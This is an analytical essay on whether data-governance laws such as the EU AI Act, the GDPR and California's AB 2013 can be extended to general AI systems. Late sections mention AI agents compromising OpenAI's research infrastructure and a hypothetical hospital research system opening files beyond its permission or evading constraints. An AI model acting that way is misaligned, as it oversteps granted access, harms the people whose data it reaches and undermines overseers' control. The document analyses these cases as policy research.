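# Can data-governance frameworks built for conventional AI be extended to artificial general intelligence?

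## Data governance, general intelligence and what "extending" a framework means

Data governance is the set of decision rights, duties, rules and records that control how organisations collect, use, keep, share and delete data. For example, it determines whether a hospital may pass patient files to a software company, what the company must record about them, and who is responsible if they leak. A data-governance framework is a law, standard or code that sets such duties. Examples include the European Union's AI Act and California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. These frameworks mostly assume that people choose the data, can describe it, and can later correct or remove it.

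Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can learn and perform roughly the full range of human intellectual tasks. Such a system might find its own data, generate more, and use both to help build its successor. Whether today's frameworks could still work in that situation depends partly on facts about the technology and partly on how terms, including "extend", are defined.

### What data governance covers

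The term "data governance" comes from data management, the work of running an organisation's databases. DAMA, the professional association for that work, describes governance as the exercise of "authority and control" over the management of data assets. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) pairs this definition with one from a 2019 review by Abraham and colleagues, which describes the authority more exactly: governance specifies who may make decisions about data and who is accountable for them. Both definitions concern assets, which are things an organisation can list with an owner, a location and an eventual date of disposal.

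Data governance sets the rules for data, and data management carries them out. A hospital board is governing when it decides that patient files must be kept for ten years and that the records office must approve every copy. The engineers who store the files, back them up and delete them in the eleventh year are managing the data. Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish the two partly by the consequences of failure, with poor management leading to lost data or an outage and poor governance leading to a penalty or the loss of a licence to operate.

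Data governance is harder to distinguish from AI governance, which covers how developers design, test and release models, whatever data they use. Wendehorst (2020), in *A Framework Paper for GPAI's work on Data Governance*, written for an international partnership of governments and experts, contrasts a "data perspective" with an "algorithms perspective" and notes that many problems fit under either. For example, if a hiring tool trained on a company's past appointments rates women lower, the fault can be described as one of data or of design. The data perspective also covers the interests of people who are described in the data or created it, such as patients and authors, who may never use the system.

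Some official definitions are much broader than DAMA's. Aaronson (2024), in *Data Governance Is Not Ready for AI*, notes that no definition is internationally accepted, and cites a United Nations version that includes "nurturing an enabling data ecosystem" and a World Bank version that includes strategic planning. Under such broad definitions, almost any future policy on AI and data would count as data governance, so the answer to whether it can be extended to AGI would trivially be yes. The question is more substantive on the narrower reading, in which someone has the right to decide about particular data and someone is accountable for the result.

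### How a current model gets its data

Developers build a large AI model in stages, and the data at each stage comes from a different place.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer assembles a huge body of text, images and other material, and the model learns to predict missing or following pieces of it. After each prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Aaronson describes two pools of material: data that the developer created, collected or acquired, and a scrape of the web, which is in effect a snapshot of a sample of it. She adds that outsiders find it hard to judge whether the scrape is accurate or representative. After pretraining, the parameters do not contain a labelled copy of each document. The model can memorise and repeat some passages, but most documents have only a diffuse influence on the parameters.

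Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, such as answers that people wrote or rated, or licensed material from one profession. A person may well have read each example. Much of fine-tuning resembles what Wendehorst describes as supervised learning, in which somebody chooses and labels pairs of inputs and correct outputs, and error or bias can enter at every step.

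In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rewards good attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Wendehorst notes that this method relies far less on collected data, although someone still has to define success. That is true of data in the ordinary sense, but if training data means all material that sets a model's parameters, it includes the model's own attempts, which no one outside the developer supplied.

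Synthetic data is data that a model generates rather than data recorded from people or the world. Developers use it to fill gaps in a collection, to cut costs, or to avoid handling sensitive originals. The practice is not new. Wendehorst already cited the games that systems play against themselves and text from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

A trained model also takes in data while people use it. With retrieval, the system searches a database or the web and gives the model what it finds for the current task, without changing the model's parameters. With memory, the system keeps notes from one session to the next. Darapaneni and colleagues observe that most organisations have no retention rule for these notes because nobody decided to store them.

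Wendehorst treats training data and the data a system handles in use as separate governance problems. Someone may care little that their file helped train a program to score other people's credit, but care a great deal when the program uses that file to score their own. For training data, the main questions are whether it will produce a sound system and whether the developer had any right to it. Accuracy about the particular person matters much more for data in use. The distinction is a good one, but the two categories already overlap. One system's output can become another's training data, as Wendehorst also says, and a developer can use conversations with a current model to train a later one.

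### Two ideas of general intelligence

Most definitions of AGI compare a system with people. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris and colleagues, rates systems on performance, which is how well they do a task compared with humans, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which they reach a given standard. A "Competent" general system would match the median skilled adult on most tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system would outdo everyone. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) report that the systems of about 2024 rated only as "Emerging", the level below Competent. They prefer five grades of generality to a split between narrow and general. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, Morris and colleagues consider only what a system can do, not how it does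 it.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model of human abilities based on a century of test results, to divide intelligence into ten equally weighted parts, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its 2025 successor, GPT-5, scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience. Other weightings are possible, and the paper warns that a total score can hide a crippling gap.

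The other idea is that AGI is a system capable of recursive self-improvement or self-replication. *Several Issues Regarding Data Governance in AGI* (Hatta, 2025) uses this as its working definition, borrowing the description from one of the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference of AI researchers. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves itself or its successor, and the improved system then makes the next improvement.

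These two ideas describe different systems. A system could match an educated adult in every domain and still be a chatbot with fixed parameters that accesses only the data people give it. Another could be excellent at improving training code but very poor at most other tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore treat the categories separately. Their "Recursive AI" conducts all AI research and development without human input, and it may arrive before or after AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes a related gap in the psychological definition, which omits autonomous agency and does not state whether performing well when prompted is enough.

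For data governance, it seems best to define AGI by its breadth of ability, and to treat self-improvement and independent data gathering as separate properties that a system may have to varying degrees. Otherwise, findings about self-copying software get mistaken for findings about intelligence. Breadth itself, though, could remove the distinction between training and use. Hendrycks and colleagues count long-term memory storage among the abilities an AGI must have, and suggest it might be an add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's weights (the bulk of its parameters) in response to experience. A system built that way never finishes training, so everything it reads while working could become training data.

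### How capable systems are in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. An agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on outside systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR's original plot showed the horizon of the leading models doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same article reports that a November 2026 update added far longer and more open-ended tasks and found some capabilities still growing exponentially. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI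 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

Fithian (2026) criticises this measure in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Reanalysing 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that tasks taking a person two minutes are barely easier for AI than tasks taking thirty. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore a much smaller advance than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases, so the early part of the curve overstates progress. Beyond thirty minutes, difficulty rises steadily with task length, so the criticism has little effect on the gains there.

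A larger reservation is that the clearest gains have come on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Reinforcement learning suits software because code either passes its tests or fails them, but the worth of a research direction may take years to show. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the results useful. Newer models have nonetheless moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on such work within a year. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research institute Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from the institute's work. The six included the two that top Epoch's own capabilities index, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

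AI systems already help to build their successors, though how much they help is an open question. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs at about twice its historical rate, plausibly 1.3 to 3 times, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. Outsiders can check little of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

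Present systems therefore have much of the property that Hatta uses to define AGI, although humans are still involved in the process. How far they meet the definitions based on breadth is unsettled. The 57% score is for a 2025 model and is a poor guide to current ones. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which treats "Levels of AGI" as a first step, argues that existing tests still lack robust comparisons with human performance.

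### Three senses of "extend"

Extending a framework can mean applying its rules unchanged to a new kind of system, or keeping its principles and rewriting the rules that carry them out. People also use the word more loosely to mean replacing the framework and keeping only its general aims. It may be possible to extend a duty in one of these senses but not in another.

An existing rule works unchanged only if developers can comply with it and compliance still protects the people it used to protect. A duty to record where each dataset came from can meet the first condition and fail the second. Suppose a model generates a million training examples after reading confidential files. The developer can comply by truthfully naming the model as the source, but a reader of the register would learn nothing about the files.

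A rewritten rule would still require that someone be able to trace training data to its origins, but the register would now record which version of the model wrote the examples, under what instructions and with which files open. That might work if the developer kept such logs and could tell from them which files shaped which examples. A replacement rule would control the system directly instead of tracing data, for instance by requiring a permit before any model helps to train another. The answer to whether the duty extends is therefore "no", "possibly" or "it no longer matters", depending on which sense of "extend" is meant.

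Some of the disagreement in the literature comes from this. Darapaneni and colleagues keep the classical definition of data governance and add a clause for information that computer systems infer, generate, remember or act upon. They also assess whether the old controls on provenance, accuracy, legal basis and retention still apply, with little change, to each state that information passes through. All four do for data that somebody collected, three do for data that has only been cleaned or joined, and none does for information that a model infers, remembers or acts upon. These results support a good deal of rewriting. Hatta, who worries about many of the same features, wants the field to develop new frameworks instead of adapting existing ones.

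Rewriting a framework can gradually become replacing it. A workable test for telling them apart is whether the rules still apply to data and whether an identifiable person or body is still accountable for that data. The longer register meets both conditions. Some of the "action control" measures that Darapaneni and colleagues propose, such as limits on which outside tools an agent may call, fail the first condition because they would apply equally to an agent that held no data worth protecting.

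### A hypothetical case: the hospital records

Suppose a group of hospitals licenses its patient records to an AI developer. The hospitals replace the patients' names with codes and keep the key. The licence allows medical research and forbids the developer from passing the records on.

The developer gives the records to a general research system, which can plan a study, write the software for it and interpret the results. The system reads the files and writes several hundred thousand synthetic cases. The patients in these cases never existed, but their symptoms, test results and outcomes follow patterns in the real files. The system then helps the developer's engineers train its successor by selecting the cases, proposing the mix of training data and checking the results. None of the hospital records themselves enter the successor's training data.

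The new collection has little data on rare diseases. The system sends agents to find more, and they copy data from patient registries and websites in several other countries, each with its own laws. No engineer picks the sites. Some of the copied data goes into the next batch of synthetic cases.

This case is mostly realistic. Synthetic records are an accepted way to avoid handling real ones, agents already search and download, and models already contribute to the training of other models. The case also doesn't require full AGI. Because engineers take part in the training, the system falls short of what Hendrycks and colleagues call Recursive AI, and it might perform well below an educated adult in some of their ten abilities. A framework that can't handle these records would therefore fail before general intelligence arrived, and one that can would still have to deal with a successor that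 needs no engineers.

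## What present frameworks require and what they assume

A developer that trains a model on hospital records may owe duties under several frameworks at once. Some frameworks apply because the records describe people, some because of the finished system's purpose, and some because the developer offers a model to the public. These conditions matter as much as the duties, since a rule does not apply to a system that never meets its conditions.

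### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, deals with training data mainly in Articles 10 and 53. Article 10 applies to high-risk systems, which are those used where a failure could seriously harm someone's health, safety or rights. The European Commission's online guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or assesses loan applications.

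Article 10 requires the provider of such a system to use data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. The rule covers training data and the separate data used to tune and test the system. The provider must also consider where the data came from and examine it for biases that could harm people. For a tool that helps nurses decide which patients to see first, that could mean checking that the training records include enough elderly patients and come from hospitals like those that will use the tool.

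Meeting this standard doesn't guarantee a fair system. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. Developers can compensate for a skewed dataset by giving more weight to under-represented examples, and no current disclosure rule covers this when they do it inside the training algorithm.

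No provider has to comply with Article 10 yet. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027 and those for systems built into regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). There is therefore no record of how the article works in practice, and the systems it eventually governs may differ a good deal from those its drafters had in mind.

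Article 53 of the EU AI Act, which already applies, covers general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform many distinct tasks, however they are used. Their providers must adopt a copyright policy and, under Article 53(1)(d), publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The Commission's July 2025 template for this summary divides sources into public datasets, licensed data, web crawls, user data and synthetic data. Providers list the web domains that supplied the most crawled material and describe how they dealt with copyright and illegal content. Article 53(1)(d) sets no standard for data quality, so a provider can train on poor data and still comply if it describes that data.

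### The GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied in the EU since 2018 and covers the processing of personal data generally, with or without AI. Its duties fall mainly on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process the data. Article 5 sets out the principles that the controller must follow:

- lawfulness, fairness and transparency: the controller needs a legal basis, such as consent, and must be open about what it does with people's data;
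- purpose limitation: it collects data for stated purposes and does not use it for incompatible ones;
- data minimisation: it processes only the personal data that the purpose requires;
- accuracy: it keeps data correct and up to date, and corrects or erases what is wrong;
- storage limitation: it keeps data in a form that identifies people no longer than the purpose requires;
- integrity and confidentiality: it protects data against leaks, loss and damage;
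- accountability: it is responsible for following the other principles and must be able to demonstrate that it does.

A controller must decide what data is for before it can work out how much is necessary or how long to keep it. If a general-purpose learner has no definite purpose, data minimisation and storage limitation become difficult to apply, as does purpose limitation.

The GDPR also gives people rights they can exercise later, including a right to have their data erased in some circumstances. The disclosure rules in Article 53 of the AI Act and in California's AB 2013 give them no comparable rights.

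### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers who build or substantially modify generative AI for public use (text reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, 2024). Developers must post a "high-level summary" of a system's training datasets online before making the system available to Californians, and again before releasing an update that materially changes it. The requirement also covers systems released since 2022. The law exempts systems used only to protect security or to operate aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies.

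The summary must cover twelve topics. The developer names the sources or owners of the datasets, explains how the datasets further the system's purpose, and gives the number and types of data points. It states whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, whether it bought or licensed the datasets, and whether they contain personal information or aggregate consumer information, which describes groups of customers without identifying anyone. It also describes any cleaning or processing, gives the collection period and the dates of first use, and discloses any use of synthetic data.

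The statute requires little disclosure about synthetic data. It defines synthetic data generation as using "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. The developer only has to state whether it did this, not why. In the hospital example, the developer could truthfully report that it trained the successor on synthetic cases, and might not have to mention the hospitals. It also would not have to provide a summary for the research system that wrote the cases if it kept that system in-house, because the duty applies only when the public gets access.

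The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup explains that an earlier version of California's bill called for a "description of each dataset". Lawmakers replaced this with a high-level summary because they recognised that a developer's selection of datasets might itself be proprietary. The firm doubts that a single collective summary satisfies the law. A bare list of sources would not show which company supplied which dataset.

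### China, Japan and voluntary standards

China regulates training data itself as well as its disclosure. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, companies offering such services to the public in mainland China must train on data from lawful sources and respect intellectual property. They need consent or another legal basis to use personal information, and must take steps to make training data more accurate and diverse. Companies that have data labelled by hand must write clear labelling rules, train the labellers and check samples of their work. All providers must explain the sources, scale and types of their training data to the regulator during an inspection, but they have no general duty to publish it.

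A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee specified that providers should not collect data from any source in which more than 5% of the content was illegal or harmful. An automated collector could apply such a threshold by sampling each site before downloading from it, so this kind of rule may carry over fairly well to systems that find their own data.

In August 2026, Japan's government published guiding principles that urge AI companies to disclose what their models learned from. The principles also cover overseas operators that provide AI in Japan, according to The Japan Times' *Government urges AI firms to disclose learning data* (2026). Because compliance is voluntary, the principles' effect depends on whether companies see some advantage in following them.

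Voluntary technical standards provide much of the detail that laws leave out. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, includes controls on acquiring data, checking its quality and recording its provenance. The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning. Researchers have proposed documents to accompany each dataset, such as the "datasheets" that Gebru and colleagues suggested in 2018. A datasheet records why someone created a dataset, how they collected it and which uses it suits. Shen and colleagues credit this kind of academic work with helping to bring about the disclosure laws.

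### What developers have disclosed

Early disclosures under AB 2013 contain little detail. OpenAI's lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. Copyright holders can't tell from it whether OpenAI used their work, as Orr notes in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026). The disclosure also groups together data from across OpenAI's systems and dates the start of collection to around 2018, according to the newsletter Popular AI in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). Readers therefore can't tell which data went into which model. In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, the blogger modelrepublic, who is sympathetic to AI companies on copyright and dislikes parts of the statute, still thinks Anthropic's disclosure obviously fails to meet the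 spirit of the law.

Developers have good reasons to be vague, because an honest summary can help someone bring a copyright or privacy suit. Shen and colleagues argue that a company may rationally prefer the smaller risk of violating the disclosure rule. AB 2013 names no enforcement agency. California would probably rely on its Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, whereas fines under the AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Private parties can sue in California only if the failure to disclose cost them money, not merely because the developer trained on their work. The state's Justice Department has asked for funds to monitor compliance, according to Popular AI.

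Even a well-funded regulator would struggle to check a summary from outside. A model repeats only some of what it learned from, so questioning it won't reveal whether the list of sources is complete. To find out whether a developer used a particular photograph, someone would have to search the training data. Shen and colleagues call this "membership access" and find that no current policy requires it. They compare this with US food labelling, which inspired many proposals for AI disclosure. When the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples in 1994, 48% of products were mislabelled for vitamin A and C content. The agency later abandoned this kind of testing.

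The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an annual assessment led by academic researchers. The December 2025 edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, 20 of which concern data. The data indicators cover matters such as the five largest sources of each kind of data, the purpose of any synthetic data, and whether an outsider could replicate the dataset. The average total score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

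Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. None adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its models. The lower average in 2025 does not purely reflect a decline in openness, because the researchers changed many of the indicators and added new companies that year. Some companies did, however, stop publishing information they had released before. Companies that had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models scored slightly higher than the others, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. The code therefore had no obvious effect on openness about data.

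In Europe, smaller developers were the first to publish adequate summaries of their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, reviewed five summaries under Article 53 and judged four adequate, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, but not Microsoft's summary for its Phi model. As of March 2026, they had found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI, although the duty had applied since August 2025. They conclude that if small teams can write a good summary, rich companies can too. Rich companies do seem able to afford it, but open models built on public datasets are also easier to describe than models that draw on licensed material, user conversations and the output of other models.

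Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests that the large providers were buying time, each waiting for another to publish first, because the Commission's AI Office could not yet enforce the rule. The AI Office gained that power on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, contrasts these requests with the cooperative supervision of the preceding year and reports that the AI Office now expects companies to have their documentation ready. The AI Office asked extra questions of providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced ones. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could prove important because an employee or data supplier may be the only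 person able to recognise a false summary.

Enforcement won't fix the weaknesses of the template. The blogger Maynard points out that nobody audits the answers, and that providers disclose whether they used a type of source but not how much of it they used. A company that trained almost entirely on licensed data ticks the same box as one that licensed a single dataset.

### The trade-secret dispute

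xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued to block AB 2013 on 29 December 2025 and published a limited disclosure the next day. It argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague to follow.

The trade-secret argument has some merit. Much of the skill in building a model lies in choosing and cleaning data, and a rival can copy a good choice more easily than discover one. xAI called the statute a "roadmap" for competitors in a motion that Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* describes. On appeal, it added that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals work out what to collect.

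California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions, and that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to publish. Judge Jesus Bernal largely accepted this argument when he refused xAI a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), the judge agreed that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had argued in hypotheticals. The company never alleged that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual. Its free-speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which the state can regulate more easily, but still saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on that issue.

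Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, observes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted general disclosures without apparent difficulty, which also weakens xAI's case. If California accepts those disclosures as sufficient, xAI will struggle to show that compliance would destroy valuable secrets. The law reaches back to 2022, which helps xAI somewhat, because developers who built models before AB 2013 existed could reasonably have expected to keep the details confidential.

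California can more easily defend a general summary against the claim that it reveals a secret, but artists and patients can learn less from such a summary. One option is for developers to give the details to a regulator and publish a shorter version. SB 53, a separate California law on the most advanced models, already allows developers to redact trade secrets from what they publish.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. The appeal concerns only whether to block California's disclosure law, AB 2013, against xAI while the case continues. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, Popular AI reports, and the disclosure duty remains in effect. Earlier in November, the same court let California require companies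 to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked required reporting on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. AB 2013 could likewise survive in part.

### Whether a list of contents is enough

Orr objects that a list of what a dataset contains cannot explain why it contains those things, so better enforcement would not satisfy him. For example, outsiders don't know how the web crawlers run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI prioritise pages. Studies of other crawlers suggest that prioritisation can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. Orr adds that developers usually write documentation afterwards, turning a series of improvised decisions into a tidy account that doesn't show where someone could have chosen differently.

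This is a good objection when someone wants to challenge how a developer built a dataset. It matters less to a photographer who wants to know whether a company copied a particular picture, because the engineers' reasons would not change whether it did. An explanation also requires somebody to have had reasons. A developer can disclose the formula a crawler follows, but when an AI agent decides which patient registries to copy, as in the hospital example, the nearest equivalent is the agent's log of its own reasoning. The developer may not have kept that log, and it may not reflect what drove the choice.

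### Six assumptions

The frameworks above rest on six assumptions about data and the people who handle it.

1. The data is a bounded set that the developer can describe before release. AB 2013 and Article 53 both require a summary of such a set, and Article 10 requires the provider to judge whether it is complete and representative. AB 2013 makes some allowance for growing collections by accepting estimates and a notice that collection is continuing. But it requires a new summary only when a developer releases a material change. A system that learned a little from every conversation might never reach that point, however far it drifted over a year.

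2. People decide what to collect. The GDPR's definition of a controller depends on somebody making such decisions. AB 2013 requires developers to explain how their datasets further the system's purpose, which makes sense only if somebody selected them with a purpose in mind. Datasheets depend on this even more heavily, because most of their questions are about the creators' intentions.

3. The developer can state the purpose in advance. Article 10 measures data against the system's "intended purpose", and the GDPR's rules on purpose, minimisation and storage all need one as a starting point. Article 53 mostly does without this assumption. The EU had already accepted, in other words, that it could regulate a model without knowing what people would use it for.

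4. The developer can correct or delete data after using it. The GDPR's accuracy principle and right to erasure depend on this, and the diffuse influence of documents on a model's parameters puts it in doubt.

5. Data comes from outside the system, so the developer can record its source. AB 2013 requires the names of sources or owners, China requires lawful sources, and ISO/IEC 42001 calls for records of provenance. The AI Act's template and AB 2013 both recognise synthetic data, but they treat it as one more type of source and do not require a full account of the material behind it.

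6. An identifiable party in a known jurisdiction answers for the data. The GDPR has its controller and the AI Act its provider, while AB 2013 defines a developer as a person, partnership, government agency or corporation. Legislators have already had to stretch this assumption across borders. The AI Act, for instance, requires many foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU.

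Some of these assumptions are doubtful even for existing AI systems. The law firm Goodwin (2025) warned that developers might be unable to establish where data scraped from the web came from or how it is licensed, and that checking for personal information could be practically infeasible for a company that builds on someone else's pretrained model. So if a framework fails on a more general system, generality may not be the cause.

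If one assumption failed, some frameworks would still work. If nobody could remove data from a trained model, the GDPR would lose an important remedy, but developers could still write the summaries that AB 2013 requires. If nobody could state a system's purpose, there would be no standard for judging its data under Article 10, but Article 53 would work much as it does now. Only the last assumption is common to all the binding rules, because a legal duty must fall on someone.

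## The argument that general intelligence needs a new framework

Hatta, a researcher at Surugadai University in Japan, argues that AGI would undermine so many of these assumptions that adapting current frameworks would not be enough.

### Hatta's argument

Hatta argues that an AGI may do seven things that ordinary AI systems do not, that current frameworks cannot handle them, and that frameworks for AGI must therefore "differ fundamentally" from current ones. For each of these seven issues, the table lists the property of the system that would cause it and the assumption from the previous section that it would break.

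| What an AGI might do | Assumption it breaks | Property that causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what data to collect and how to use it | People decide what to collect, for a purpose stated in advance | Independent data gathering |
| Keep or discard data by its own criteria | The developer can correct or delete data | Independent control of storage |
| Pass data directly to other AGIs | The data is a bounded set that the developer can describe | Systems that exchange data without people |
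| Change how it processes data as it improves | The developer can record where data came from | Self-improvement |
| Create data and insights that nobody clearly owns | Data comes from outside the system | Data generation |
| Spread copies of itself across borders | An identifiable party in a known jurisdiction answers for the data | Self-replication |
| Change faster than its rules | None of the six | Rapid self-improvement |

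The seventh issue fits none of the six assumptions because it concerns lawmaking. A rule could describe a system perfectly when enacted and be useless a year later.

The seven issues alone don't show that general intelligence needs a new framework. That conclusion also requires that a framework can't be repaired once one of its assumptions fails, and there are counterexamples. The EU AI Act already regulates general-purpose models without relying on a stated purpose, and it reaches many foreign providers through representatives. In both cases, an assumption failed and legislators rewrote the rule. Hatta would need to show that the seven issues are worse than these, or that together they leave too little of the old framework to be worth keeping.

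Hatta's conclusion is also more confident than its premises, since Hatta says that an AGI "may" or "could" do most of these things but that the frameworks "must" differ. A precautionary argument could justify the conclusion on the grounds that it makes sense to prepare for something that is only possible if the harm would be severe and hard to reverse. But that argument depends on how likely each issue is and how much preparation would cost, and Hatta estimates neither.

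The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Several of its predictions rely on older works about future AI. For example, Hatta cites Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for the idea that a system might develop its own ways of collecting data. One of the few experimental results Hatta uses comes from a 2021 study in which Carlini and colleagues extracted memorised training data from a language model. Hatta infers from this that an AGI might reconstruct protected data from other models' parameters. That is plausible, but the study tested a conventional system, so it gives at least as much reason to worry about conventional systems.

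### Self-improvement, breadth and control

The table does not include breadth of ability among its properties. A broadly capable chatbot with fixed parameters would raise the question of who owns what it writes, but hardly any of the other six issues. A much narrower system might train on its own computer-checked mathematical proofs and use what it learns to build a better version of itself. That system would improve itself recursively, but its data would include no patients or customers whose consent was needed.

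The argument depends on Hatta's choice to define AGI by self-improvement or self-replication. A reader could accept all seven issues and still not know whether a broadly capable system without those properties needs a new framework. Broad capability does cause one serious problem, the lack of a definite purpose, but Hatta's list mentions this only briefly.

Several of the issues have also arisen without AGI, including independent data gathering, training data written by models and the exchange of information between agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes an experiment in which a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, proposing hypotheses, testing them and sharing their findings. These examples are milder than what Hatta has in mind. The agents worked for one company on a problem that people had chosen, whereas Hatta imagines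 exchanges too fast and complex for anyone to follow, perhaps in formats that people can't read.

Current systems already raise these issues, so the problems Hatta describes are more credible because they are no longer pure forecasts. But this also weakens Hatta's argument, because it suggests that the cause is autonomy. Autonomy comes in degrees, so there may be no point at which the old frameworks stop working and new ones have to replace them.

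Other parts of the argument are really about controlling the system. Hatta worries that a self-improving AGI might expand its original data access or get better at evading constraints. Suppose the hospitals' research system has permission to read cancer files and opens the psychiatric files as well. The GDPR's confidentiality principle and the hospitals' licence already cover unauthorised access. Neither can make a system comply if it ignores rules, and a new data-governance framework couldn't either.

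In July 2026, for example, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to the September edition of its *Research acceleration* (2026). The company temporarily shut down a computing service used for training, restored it with more restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. These measures were meant to contain the agents and would have made sense whatever data the agents had accessed. Hatta partly accepts the point, since the first of the paper's five recommendations is to build constraints into the system itself, which Hatta links to research on AI alignment.

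Two of the seven issues, traceability and the speed of change, apply only if AI systems can improve themselves, so it matters how close current systems are to that ability.

### How much AI research AI now does

Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI to estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from about 1% early in the year. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research, but Claude did not operate fully autonomously in any part of the work measured. Anthropic proposed this measure and others on oversight and computing power in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from within the company.

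OpenAI measures something different, which is how often agents finish the tasks that its researchers give them. The November edition of its report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), has the subtitle *The jagged frontier*, and the results are indeed uneven. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Work given to agents | Earlier success rate without human help | Latest success rate |
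|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | no comparison given | 79% (August–October) |
| Writing code to run and serve models | no comparison given | 25% (August–October) |

Success roughly doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones in seven months. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the rise doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. According to the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the preceding six months.

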